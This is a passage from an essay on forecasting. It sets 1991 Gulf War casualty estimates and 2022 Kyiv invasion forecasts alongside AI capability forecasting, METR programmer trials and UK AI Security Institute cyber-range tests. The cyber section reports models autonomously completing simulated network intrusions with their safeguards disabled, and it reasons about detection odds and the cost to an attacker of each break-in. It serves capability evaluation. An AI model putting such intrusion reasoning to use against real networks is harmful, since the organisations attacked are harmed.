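| Epstein | 1,049–4,136 | 2,295–11,923 | 3,344–16,059 |
| Dupuy, air campaign only | 190–315 | 190–315 | 380–630 |
| Dupuy, with a ground attack | 564–2,068 | 1,858–9,222 | 2,422–11,290 |
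| Mearsheimer | under 1,000 | not given | not given |
| Cioffi-Revilla, all sides | 100,000 to about 1 million | not given | not given |
| **Official American outcome** | **148** | **467** | **615** |

The actual casualty count comes from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast*, which also counts 235 American deaths outside combat. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, gives a lower count of 102 killed and 417 wounded. The difference between the two counts is small compared with the forecast errors. The Pentagon's low figure was 33 times the official total, Posen's was 6.5 times and Epstein's was 5.4 times.

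Dupuy thought his totals were probably accurate to within 50%. With that margin, the institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* gives a range of 380 to 16,645 casualties. The actual total, 615, falls within that range only because one of Dupuy's plans had no ground attack. For the plans with a ground attack, the low end of the range was 1,451, more than twice the actual total.

Mearsheimer's forecast was the best of these, although "under 1,000 killed" is an upper limit and would have been just as correct with 900 deaths. He also expected a breakthrough in the middle of the Iraqi defences and didn't foresee the long air campaign. He was right about what mattered most, but one good forecast can't show that judging quality is generally better than using a model.

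Cioffi-Revilla forecast between 100,000 and about 1 million combat deaths (5 to about 6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The number of Iraqi dead is still disputed. If it was around 3,000, in line with one estimate of no more than a few thousand, even the low end of the forecast was more than 30 times too high. Cioffi-Revilla had stated exactly what would prove the forecast wrong, which few others did, but had also called failure scientifically unlikely. The data on great-power wars included many opponents much more capable than Iraq.

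### How the models worked

Dupuy's model gives each side a combat power, which in simplified form is

*P* = *S* × *V* × *C*

Here *S* is the strength of its weapons, *V* adjusts for circumstances such as terrain, defensive positions and surprise, and *C* is the relative skill of its troops. Dupuy estimated *C* from past battles. If an army kept doing better than expected from its weapons and circumstances, he credited the difference to skill. The model predicts that the side with the higher *P* will win. It estimates casualties separately by adjusting historical daily loss rates for the size of the forces and the conditions of the battle.

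Because the model multiplies its inputs, moderate errors can compound into a large one. Dupuy assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 for the coalition. If, for simplicity, troop numbers stand in for weapons, circumstances are equal and coalition troops are twice as effective, the coalition's advantage is 435/480 × 2, or 1.8 to one. The coalition actually had about 540,000 ground troops, and only 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis were left when the ground attack began. If coalition troops were three times as effective, not twice, the advantage was 540/210 × 3, or 7.7 to one.

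When Dupuy reviewed the forecast in March 1991, he said he had underestimated the effect of the bombing, how surprised the Iraqi forces would be and the coalition's superiority in skill. With corrected inputs, his model gave just under 500 American casualties for the ground war, which is close to what happened. This is weak evidence for the model, because Dupuy knew the outcome by then and didn't publish the details of the calculation.

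In a simplified form of Epstein's day-by-day model, the attacker's losses on a given day are

losses = *A* × *r* × (1 − *w*/*w*ₘₐₓ)

where *A* is the size of the attacking force, *r* is the share of it that a full day's fighting would cost, and *w* is how fast the defender is withdrawing, up to a maximum of *w*ₘₐₓ. An exchange ratio then converts the attacker's losses into the defender's. Both sides adapt. A defender who is losing more than he will accept falls back faster, and an attacker who is losing too much eases off.

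Suppose 300,000 attackers would lose 0.1% of their number in each full day of fighting. If the defender stands firm for 15 days, the attackers lose about 4,500. If he withdraws at half the maximum speed throughout, they lose about 2,250. The attackers' losses depend heavily on how hard the defender fights and how long he stays, and Epstein overestimated both for Iraq.

The problem extended beyond these two models. Kuhn (1992), in *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, found that the casualty estimates and simulations then in use missed important patterns in records of real operations.

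### Epstein's defence of his model

Epstein denied that the war had refuted his model. "My model is a model of war," he told reporters. "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* and the Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* both quoted this reply.

A forecast that begins "if the Iraqis fight" isn't refuted when they don't. But Congress and the public wanted to know how many casualties to expect, which also depended on how likely the Iraqis were to fight. Suppose Epstein had expected 3,344 casualties if they fought and 500 if they gave up, and thought the two equally likely. The average, about 1,900, would have been well below the lowest figure he gave.

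The reply also treats the Iraqi collapse as separate from the war. The coalition bombed the Iraqi army for weeks, partly to destroy its ability and willingness to resist. If that worked, the collapse was an effect of the war, and a model of the war should have allowed for it. Epstein's equations let a defender retreat under pressure, so his model could represent at least some kinds of weak resistance.

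The strongest objection is that some Iraqi units did fight, including parts of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. They lost badly and caused very few American losses. The lack of resistance therefore explains why there was so little fighting, but not why that fighting was so one-sided.

AI forecasters can make the same kind of excuse. Someone who predicts a model will do well in an office can say afterwards that the staff never used it properly, and someone who predicts it will fail can say that the successful users had unusual help. Either excuse may be true, but the forecaster should have stated the condition beforehand and estimated how likely it was.

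### A figure that served an argument

Edward Luttwak, a defence analyst, told the Senate in November 1990 that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. After the war, he told The Seattle Times that he had never intended to give his real forecast. He had wanted the military to rely on air power, and said that as an advocate "you only make forecasts when they are conducive to your advocacy".

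Senators could not have known this from the number. Luttwak's admission also makes the agreement among experts less impressive, because people who expected few losses and had no policy to promote had less reason to publish a figure. Stephen Hess of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that it had been hard to find experts arguing the other side.

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do and to play down the models' dangers. Critics of the industry also have causes to advance. A forecaster should ask whether whoever published a figure would also have published the opposite result, and should prefer tests by people whose pay and reputation don't depend on the outcome.

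### Why the losses were so low

The political scientist John Mueller thought the main reason was that the Iraqis hardly fought. Mueller (1995) argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that poor leadership and low morale explain the outcome better than American firepower or clever tactics. In his view, whatever will to fight the Iraqis had was mostly gone before the bombing began.

Mueller also thought there were far fewer Iraqi troops than the American military believed. The military had counted 545,000 in and around Kuwait, in 42 or 43 divisions. A later study for the House Armed Services Committee found that many of those units were well under strength, and estimated that about 183,000 troops remained when the ground attack began. Before the war, Iraqi soldiers often got a week's leave for every three or four weeks at the front, and many never came back. American intelligence had little chance to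 notice because Washington, afraid of starting the war too early, had forbidden reconnaissance flights over Iraq and occupied Kuwait. As with the Soviet army before 1963, analysts had counted divisions and assumed they were at full strength.

American commanders gave more credit to air power. They told reporters that six weeks of bombing had destroyed supply lines, vehicles and, above all, Iraqi morale. The US Air Force's survey of the war, which The Dupuy Institute cites, estimated that 336,000 Iraqi troops were in the area in January. It also estimated that 25% to 30% of them deserted during the air campaign and that bombing killed or wounded about 10%.

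Mueller, however, thinks most deserters had left before the bombing began, because walking home afterwards meant crossing a trackless desert or using roads that the Iraqi army watched. If he is right, much of the bombing was unnecessary. The question is hard to settle because the coalition never attacked an Iraqi force of this size without bombing it first.

Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, offered a third explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He argued that the losses were so low because American technology and Iraqi weakness combined, and that neither was enough by itself.

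His main example was the Battle of 73 Easting, where American cavalry met Republican Guard tanks in blowing sand on 26 February. The Americans had thermal sights, which detect heat and let them see the Iraqi tanks first. But the Iraqis had also made serious mistakes. They hadn't arranged proper warning of an attack, and they had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in fully. The piles showed where the tanks were and didn't stop American shells.

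Biddle simulated the battle on a computer under other conditions. American losses rose considerably when the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also when the Americans lacked their technological advantages. He pointed out that US Marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses, which is hard to explain by technology alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would suffer 1,000 casualties in a battle between equals. Better sights reduce this only to 800 against a competent defender, because his tanks are still well hidden. A defender's mistakes reduce it only to 700 if the attacker has ordinary sights, because the attacker can't exploit most of them. If each factor worked separately, the two together would reduce casualties to 560. Biddle argues that the number would be far lower, perhaps 100 in this example, because better sights are most useful against a defender who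 has left himself exposed.

Biddle's explanation best fits the battles that were fought, while Mueller's better explains why there were so few. The two explanations imply different forecasts for a later war. If Biddle is right, the same American army might have suffered losses as high as the prewar forecasts against a more skilful opponent. The 1990 forecasts may therefore have been reasonable for an opponent more skilful than Iraq.

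The overestimates also did harm. Mueller argues that they led to needless bombing, delayed the ground attack and contributed to a decision to stop the war too soon. But he also thinks the overwhelming force they inspired helped the coalition win without killing many Iraqis. Anderson adds that Army planners gave medical supplies priority over combat power.

### How small gaps grow over many steps

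Skill can have a disproportionate effect for an AI model too, because long tasks consist of many steps. If a model must complete *n* steps in a row, and succeeds at each with probability *p* independently of the others, its chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
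| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Improving from 95% to 99% per step raises the success rate on a 50-step task from 8% to 61%. A forecaster who saw a four-point gain on short tasks and expected the same gain on long ones would badly underestimate the improvement.

A model can also become more reliable by correcting its mistakes. If it gets 5% of steps wrong but notices and fixes four out of five of those errors, only 1% of steps end in failure, and its chance of finishing rises to the same 61%. This is one reason models that check their work can improve quickly on long tasks even when they make almost as many mistakes as before.

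The formula leaves out a lot, including differences in difficulty between steps. If a model can never do one of the steps, its chance of finishing is zero, however reliable it is on the others. Results from cyberattack tests allow a rough check of the formula.

### The cyber tests of April and December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. An easier range, The Last Ones, copies a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

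The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply that it succeeded at each step 97.6% of the time, and it should have finished 46% of its attempts. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 95.3% per step and 22% of attempts finished. Both models finished less often than this, perhaps by chance in such small samples or because the later steps were harder. Either way, a difference of about two percentage points per step is enough to make a large difference in how often a model finishes.

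A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

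AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never succeeded.

| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small and weakly defended | hardened, with a security review of its design |
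| Deliberately planted way in | yes | no |
| Automated security controls | few | yes |
| Security team responding to the attack | no | no |
| Successes | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 |
| No successes | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a successful attack took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest single run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

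Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so a cautious forecaster might use 78% as a lower limit. A model that fails ten times out of ten might still be able to do the task, because a model with a 26% success rate has a 5% chance of that result. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

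### What the tests suggest about defended networks

AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describe several differences between Zero Energy and a real company network, some of which made the attack easier. Nobody watched for intruders or responded to them, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

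Other differences could make the test easier or harder than attacking a real network. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer possible ways in. The models also had no internet access.

The missing security team matters most, because small chances of detection compound over a long attack, just as small gains in the attacker's reliability do. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and each has a 2% chance of alerting a team that then stops it. Even a model that never failed on an unwatched network would succeed only 36% of the time. If the chance of an alert were 5% per step, it would succeed 8% of the time.

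But a team that takes a day to investigate an alert would be too late to stop most attacks that last 15 hours. A model might also behave more cautiously if there were a penalty for being detected. In the April tests, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so we can't infer from those results how quiet the models could be if they tried.

A 36% success rate may also be good enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into. If each attempt costs $168, he would spend about $470 per success. Forecasters can therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same test, depending on whether they are assessing one well-defended company or the total number of break-ins.

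Real defenders may be weaker than the designers of a cyber range assume. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A company's security plan may list a round-the-clock team when only one employee is on duty at night. A forecaster who relied on the plan would overestimate the defence, much as analysts overestimated Iraq's army by counting divisions without asking how many soldiers were on leave. An automated control, unlike a soldier, can't lose the will to fight, so that part of Mueller's explanation has no close counterpart in software.

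Evidence from real attacks is still limited. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre found that attackers were using familiar weaknesses and that AI was making their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is good evidence of a growing danger to poorly defended organisations, but not much evidence about the danger to well-defended ones.

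OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other criteria, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers its results consistent with that rating for both Astra models. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that these models can break into some hardened networks when nobody intervenes. The tests can't establish how often the models would succeed against a capable security team, so a forecaster should put a wide range on that success rate until someone has tested it.

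### Forecasting sudden jumps

AISI's results jumped from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra. Other tests show a large but less abrupt improvement between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used several sets of challenges, including FrontierCyber, which involves real software and hardware. The success rate on FrontierCyber rose from 14% to 63% on easy problems, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult problems, labelled Elite.

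Zero Energy was too easy for GPT-6 Astra and too hard for the other model, while the Elite problems were too hard for both. A forecaster might wrongly conclude from Zero Energy alone that GPT-6 Astra had an entirely new ability, or from the Elite problems alone that nothing had changed.

The compounding formula shows how steady progress can produce a jump like this. On a 50-step task, raising reliability per step from 94% to 99.5% raises the success rate from 5% to 78%. The formula doesn't establish that this happened on Zero Energy. AISI also saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which was new on its ranges, so part of the improvement may have come from a change in approach.

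Forecasters can get some warning by measuring partial progress. Before Mythos Preview, every model's success rate on The Last Ones was zero, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack. If testers publish the average number of steps completed as well as the success rate, forecasters can see models getting closer to completing a task before one succeeds.

Forecasters should also avoid basing a forecast on a single best guess about reliability. Suppose a forecaster thinks a future model is equally likely to be 95% or 99% reliable per step. Using the midpoint of 97% gives a 22% chance of completing a 50-step task. But the chance is 8% at 95% reliability and 61% at 99%, which averages to 34%. The midpoint forecast is too low because it gives too little weight to the possibility that the model will be very good. The error is larger for a 100-step task, where the midpoint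 gives 5% instead of 19%.

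## Supply and support, from the advance on Kyiv to AI at work

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, most Western officials and analysts who made forecasts expected Russia to win within days or weeks. Five weeks later, the Russian army gave up its attempt to take Kyiv and left northern Ukraine. The forecasters compared the two sides' troops, tanks and aircraft, but paid much less attention to whether Russian units would have the fuel, maps, radios and orders they needed. A company that buys an AI system because of its test scores can make a similar mistake, since the system will also need information, permissions and people to check its work.

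### What officials and analysts expected

In closed hearings on 2 and 3 February, General Mark Milley, America's highest-ranking officer, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of an invasion. He expected Ukraine to lose 15,000 troops and Russia 4,000, according to Fox News.

Published forecasts were similar. The military historian Hew Strachan quotes several in a foreword that the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted in 2024. In December 2021, the Financial Times reported that Russia could overrun Ukraine's army in weeks. Two days before the invasion, Michael Kofman and Jeffrey Edmonds, both specialists in the Russian military, argued in Foreign Affairs that Ukraine was too large for its weaker army to defend effectively. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) cites another example, a January 2022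 Foreign Policy article titled "The West's Weapons Won't Make Any Difference to Ukraine".

Strachan thinks the forecasters relied too heavily on the *Military Balance*, the yearbook that Marshall criticised in 1966. The table below gives the troop and aircraft counts he quotes. The artillery figures come from *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), and the size of the invasion force comes from CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*.

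| What is counted | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 |
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 |
| Reservists | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 |
| Guns and howitzers | 2,433 | 1,176 | 2.1 |
| Rocket launchers | 3,547 | 1,680 | 2.1 |
| Russian invasion force against Ukraine's active troops | 150,000–190,000 | 209,000 | 0.7–0.9 |

Russia had four times as many active troops as Ukraine, but it invaded with fewer troops than Ukraine already had. The force was even less adequate for an occupation. CSIS calculates that Russia sent about 4 soldiers for every 1,000 Ukrainians, whereas controlling a hostile population has sometimes taken 20 per 1,000. At that rate Russia would have needed about 880,000 soldiers, nearly its whole active force.

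On 10 March, two weeks into the war, senators asked the heads of the intelligence agencies what had gone wrong. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said her analysts had expected Vladimir Putin to underestimate Ukrainian resistance, but had done less well at predicting the trouble he would have with his own military (Washington Examiner's *Botched assessment of Ukraine’s will to fight mirrors Afghan intel failures*). Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment on my part" (The Independent).

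### From the border to the withdrawal

On the first day, two waves of ten Russian helicopters flew airborne troops to Hostomel airport, less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv. The Ukrainians shelled the airport and drove the troops off with a counterattack. Russian forces took it a day later, but by then it was too damaged to serve as a quick way into the capital.

Russian armoured units reached Kyiv's suburbs within 48 hours. In some areas the army advanced up to 120 miles in two days, then stopped for several days because it had used up the fuel and supplies it carried. Around Kharkiv, close to the Russian border, the attack failed almost at once. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, Russian commanders could see by the third day that their plan had gone seriously wrong.

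Ukraine used the time to call up reservists and form infantry battalions from military cadets and their teachers. Two artillery brigades near Kyiv did much of the damage to the Russian columns, more than the Western anti-tank missiles that got most of the publicity. Ukrainians also used dams to raise the River Irpin by 50 to 70 centimetres, which made the small river hard to cross.

Russia's air force did not make up for the army's difficulties. On the fifteenth day of the invasion, Berrier told senators that Russia still had not won control of Ukraine's airspace (Senate Intelligence Committee, *ATA SSCI Transcript 10 March 2022*, 2022). The Russians had left the Kyiv area by 2 April, and on 5 April Milley told Congress that the war could last years.

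The forecasts were closer to the truth in the south. Russian troops took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting and soon surrounded Mariupol. At the peak, Russia held 27% of Ukraine, according to The National Interest. A forecast of large Russian gains would have been right, but most forecasters had predicted that Ukraine would collapse.

### How the advance failed

Russian planners allowed ten days for the invasion and expected to annex Ukraine by August. Zabrodskyi and colleagues, who include a Ukrainian general and had access to captured Russian orders, describe a plan made by a very small group of officials, many from the FSB, Russia's security service. FSB surveys had suggested that most Ukrainians were apathetic about politics and distrusted their leaders. The planners credited Ukraine with only 40,000 additional troops, and they had no alternative plan in case the Ukrainians fought.

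They also kept the plan secret from most of the people who had to carry it out. Even some deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand, and most units received their orders about 24 hours ahead. The secrecy helped Russia mislead Ukraine about where the main attack would come, and gave Russia a 12-to-one advantage north of Kyiv. (Strachan writes that Russia never had even three to one locally, but the higher figure comes from Zabrodskyi and colleagues, who had the Ukrainian General Staff's data.) By the usual three-to-one rule, an advantage of 12 to one should have been more than enough.

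But a unit with a day's notice can't prepare properly. Many units lacked fuel, food and ammunition. Some had maps so old that whole towns were missing from them. Soldiers drove into towns with their weapons unloaded because they did not expect a battle, and asked the inhabitants where they were. The inhabitants told the Ukrainian army, which shelled the soldiers. Different units took the same roads and blocked each other at junctions.

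The units were weaker than a count would suggest. Russia fought in *battalion tactical groups*, which combined infantry, tanks and artillery and had 600 to 800 soldiers on paper. CSIS thinks those in Ukraine were probably closer to 600 and short of infantry. About half the soldiers in a group, and its commanders, had often barely met before it formed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues compare two groups that fought near each other that April, one with about 400 soldiers and 6 tanks and the other with about 800 soldiers and 14 tanks. Senior commanders gave such unequal groups the same kinds of task, repeating the mistake American analysts made with Soviet divisions before 1963.

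Only about 150 soldiers in each group did support work. A group had on average one light and one heavy recovery vehicle, which was enough for a short advance but not for towing broken tanks a hundred miles. Crews abandoned many vehicles that a mechanic could have repaired.

Communications failed too. Many Russian units had not had time to exchange the encryption keys for their radios, and some soldiers took mobile phones from local people. In March, only 10% to 20% of the radio traffic the Ukrainians intercepted between brigades and battalion groups concerned the conduct of the fighting. Most of the rest was about the units' locations, which Ukrainian gunners were also trying to find.

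### An estimate based on trucks

In November 2021, three months before the invasion, Alex Vershinin described part of this problem in *Feeding the Bear*, published by War on the Rocks. Vershinin, an American army officer who had worked on supply experiments, asked how far Russian trucks could keep an army supplied, mainly in an attack on Poland or the Baltic states.

The Russian army moves most of its supplies by train and needs trucks to carry them from the railway to the front. Vershinin assumed that a truck works 12 hours a day, takes an hour to load and an hour to unload, and drives at 45 miles an hour. For a distance of *d* miles and a speed of *v*, the number of trips it can make in a day is

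trips = 12 / (2 + 2*d*/*v*), rounded down

The columns for 15 miles an hour apply the same formula to a crowded road:

| Distance from the depot | Round trip at 45 mph | Trips a day | Round trip at 15 mph | Trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 hours | 3 | 8 hours | 1 |
| 90 miles | 6 hours | 2 | 14 hours | fewer than 1 |
| 180 miles | 10 hours | 1 | 26 hours | fewer than 1 |

An army with just enough trucks to supply itself 45 miles from its depots receives a third less than it needs at 90 miles, and two-thirds less at 180. Vershinin concluded that Russia could not fully supply an offensive beyond about 90 miles. Russia's army also needed unusually large amounts of supplies because it relied on artillery. A Russian field army had 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and reloading each one took a whole truckload. Reloading after a single volley could therefore occupy about half the general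 cargo trucks in the brigade that supplied the army.

Vershinin got some of his figures from the Military Balance, which listed 10 supply brigades for Russia's 12 field armies and 4 army corps. Anyone who had looked up the number of tanks could have found the number of supply brigades there too. Marshall's old complaint about the yearbook therefore needs a small qualification, because a reader who counted the right things could learn a lot from it. Vershinin advised anyone watching the Ukrainian border to track supply dumps instead of battalion groups.

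His estimate fits the halt after 120 miles well, but it doesn't explain every failure. Kyiv is only about 90 miles by road from Belarus, so the columns on the western bank of the Dnipro were roughly within his limit. As the table shows, a crowded road can do as much harm as a long one. Kharkiv was even closer to Russian depots, and the attack there failed immediately.

Vershinin's later forecast was too favourable to Russia. On 10 March, in Modern War Institute's *Russia’s Logistical Problems May Slow Down Russia’s Advance*, he wrote that supply problems were unlikely to be fatal. He expected the Kyiv operation only to take longer, as the army captured railway lines, brought supplies forward and attacked again. But the lines to Kyiv ran through cities that the Russians had bypassed and never captured. He had identified the supply weakness in 2021 but underestimated how much it would matter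 once Ukrainians were attacking the trucks.

### The charge of analytic failure

Eliot Cohen had criticised overconfident estimates of the NATO balance in 1988. In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), he and Phillips O'Brien, another historian, wrote that the experts' judgements had been "wildly at variance with reality". They examined 181 publications from think tanks, newspapers and magazines, and held workshops with some of the experts. They found that most of the influential analysis came from perhaps ten to twenty people, who knew Russia's army well but had hardly studied Ukraine's.

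Cohen and O'Brien objected to the analysts' certainty as much as to their error. In their view, the analysts had cited and approved one another's work and treated outsiders with some disdain. They also argued that the error did harm, because governments that expected Ukraine to lose quickly saw little point in sending it advanced weapons.

Better information was available from the American, British and Canadian officers who had trained Ukrainian soldiers for years, and some retired American generals who knew Ukraine were more optimistic than the specialists. Strachan writes that Britain treated its trainers' reports as a matter of defence relations and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion* points out that American officials had worked closely with Ukrainian units and had no such access to Russian units, yet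 were more confident about Russia.

Two months into the war, Edmonds, one of the specialists who wrote the Foreign Affairs forecast, replied in War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022). He accepted that the Russians had done much worse than most people expected. But he distinguished weaknesses in the Russian military itself from failures peculiar to this invasion, which he attributed to Moscow's false and chauvinistic assumptions about Ukraine. Foreign Affairs' *How Not to Invade a Nation* makes a related argument about how Russia used its forces. Under Russian doctrine, commanders were supposed to choose the most important objective and concentrate on it, but in Ukraine they attacked nearly everywhere at once.

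Cohen and O'Brien reject the defence that an ignorant president spoiled a competent army's plan. They found no evidence that the General Staff had objected to attacking on so many fronts. Poor supply and columns that light infantry could ambush would have caused trouble under a better plan too.

Mariupol is a rough test of these explanations. Russian commanders expected heavy resistance there and told their units what they had to achieve. The same army, with many of the same faults, surrounded the city within about a week and eventually took it. Zabrodskyi and colleagues treat this as evidence of what proper preparation could have done elsewhere. But Mariupol was cut off from help, as Kyiv never was, and the first Russian groups to attack lost heavily because their tanks and infantry worked together badly. Preparation mattered a great deal, but so did weaknesses that no change of plan could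 have removed.

The false assumptions and the secrecy best explain the chaos of the first week. The shortage of support troops and trained radio operators better explains why the army near Kyiv was still in trouble a month later, long after its commanders knew they faced a real war. Neither set of problems would have been decisive if the Ukrainians had not fought, and the specialists had studied the Ukrainians least.

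Edmonds's reply therefore explains much of the Russian failure, but it doesn't answer the complaint about certainty. Analysts who knew that the outcome depended on a plan they had not seen could have given two forecasts, one for a well-prepared invasion and one for a badly prepared one. Epstein made the same mistake in 1991, when his unstated condition was that the Iraqis would fight. The critics' argument also has a weakness, because they chose a case where the experts were wrong. The political scientist Paul Poast, cited in The National Interest, thinks this failure was not unusual, because wars are inherently hard to predict. To show that these experts were unusually bad, someone would need to score all their forecasts.

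### What an AI system needs around it

Testers supply most of what a model needs before the test begins. In SWE-bench, someone has described each bug, set up a working copy of the code and written the checks. At work, the firm has to supply these things, and it may not have assigned anyone to do so.

A model that answers customer complaints, for instance, needs the order history, the current refund policy, permission to issue a refund and a person to take over difficult cases. If each is in place for 90% of complaints, independently of the others, all four are in place for only 65.6%. A model that handles 95% of complaints correctly in a test would therefore resolve about 62.3% of them in use. Replacing it with a perfect model would add only 3.3 percentage points, while having all four kinds of support in place for every complaint would add 32.7.

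Some kinds of support are much easier to provide for software than for an army. Once a firm has connected a model to its order records, the connection works for every copy of the model. Unlike a supply line, it doesn't get longer as the work expands, and competitors don't usually attack it. People's time is a closer equivalent to Russia's trucks, because an experienced employee can check only so much work in a day, however quickly a model produces it.

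### Two trials with programmers

METR's 2025 trial, which CSIS cites in its essay on defence benchmarks, shows how far results can differ from expectations even when the users are experts. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each that they needed to do anyway. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. For the tasks done with AI, most programmers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

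Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval, 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The sixteen programmers in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them. They also knew their projects so well that a model without that knowledge was of little help. Sixteen people working on familiar code can't represent all programmers, so the trial isn't good evidence that AI slows down beginners or people working on something new.

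Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The repeat involved 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

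METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Leaving out those tasks can hide a large effect. If ten tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest, it saves 15% overall. A trial that leaves out those three tasks will find no saving.

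The 2025 forecasts overestimated what the tools did for these programmers, but applying the 19% slowdown to the tools of 2026 would probably have led to an underestimate of about the same size.

### From more code to more software

Programmers may write more code without their firm producing much more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. *Pull requests*, or proposed changes to the code, did double per developer. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the additional changes were not obviously worse.

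It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI and how much to the order. Developers told to double their number of changes can split one change into two. Reversing a change is also a fairly extreme step, and clumsy code can stay in place for years. Still, the firm got twice as many changes through its process without an increase in reversals, which no one would have expected from METR's first trial.

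Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang studied whether AI's gains in coding led to more software being released and used. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A forecaster who expected releases to grow as fast as coding activity would have overestimated their growth by up to a factor of six.

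A formula that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl devised for parallel computers shows how such a gap can arise. If writing code takes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part *s* times faster, total output is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

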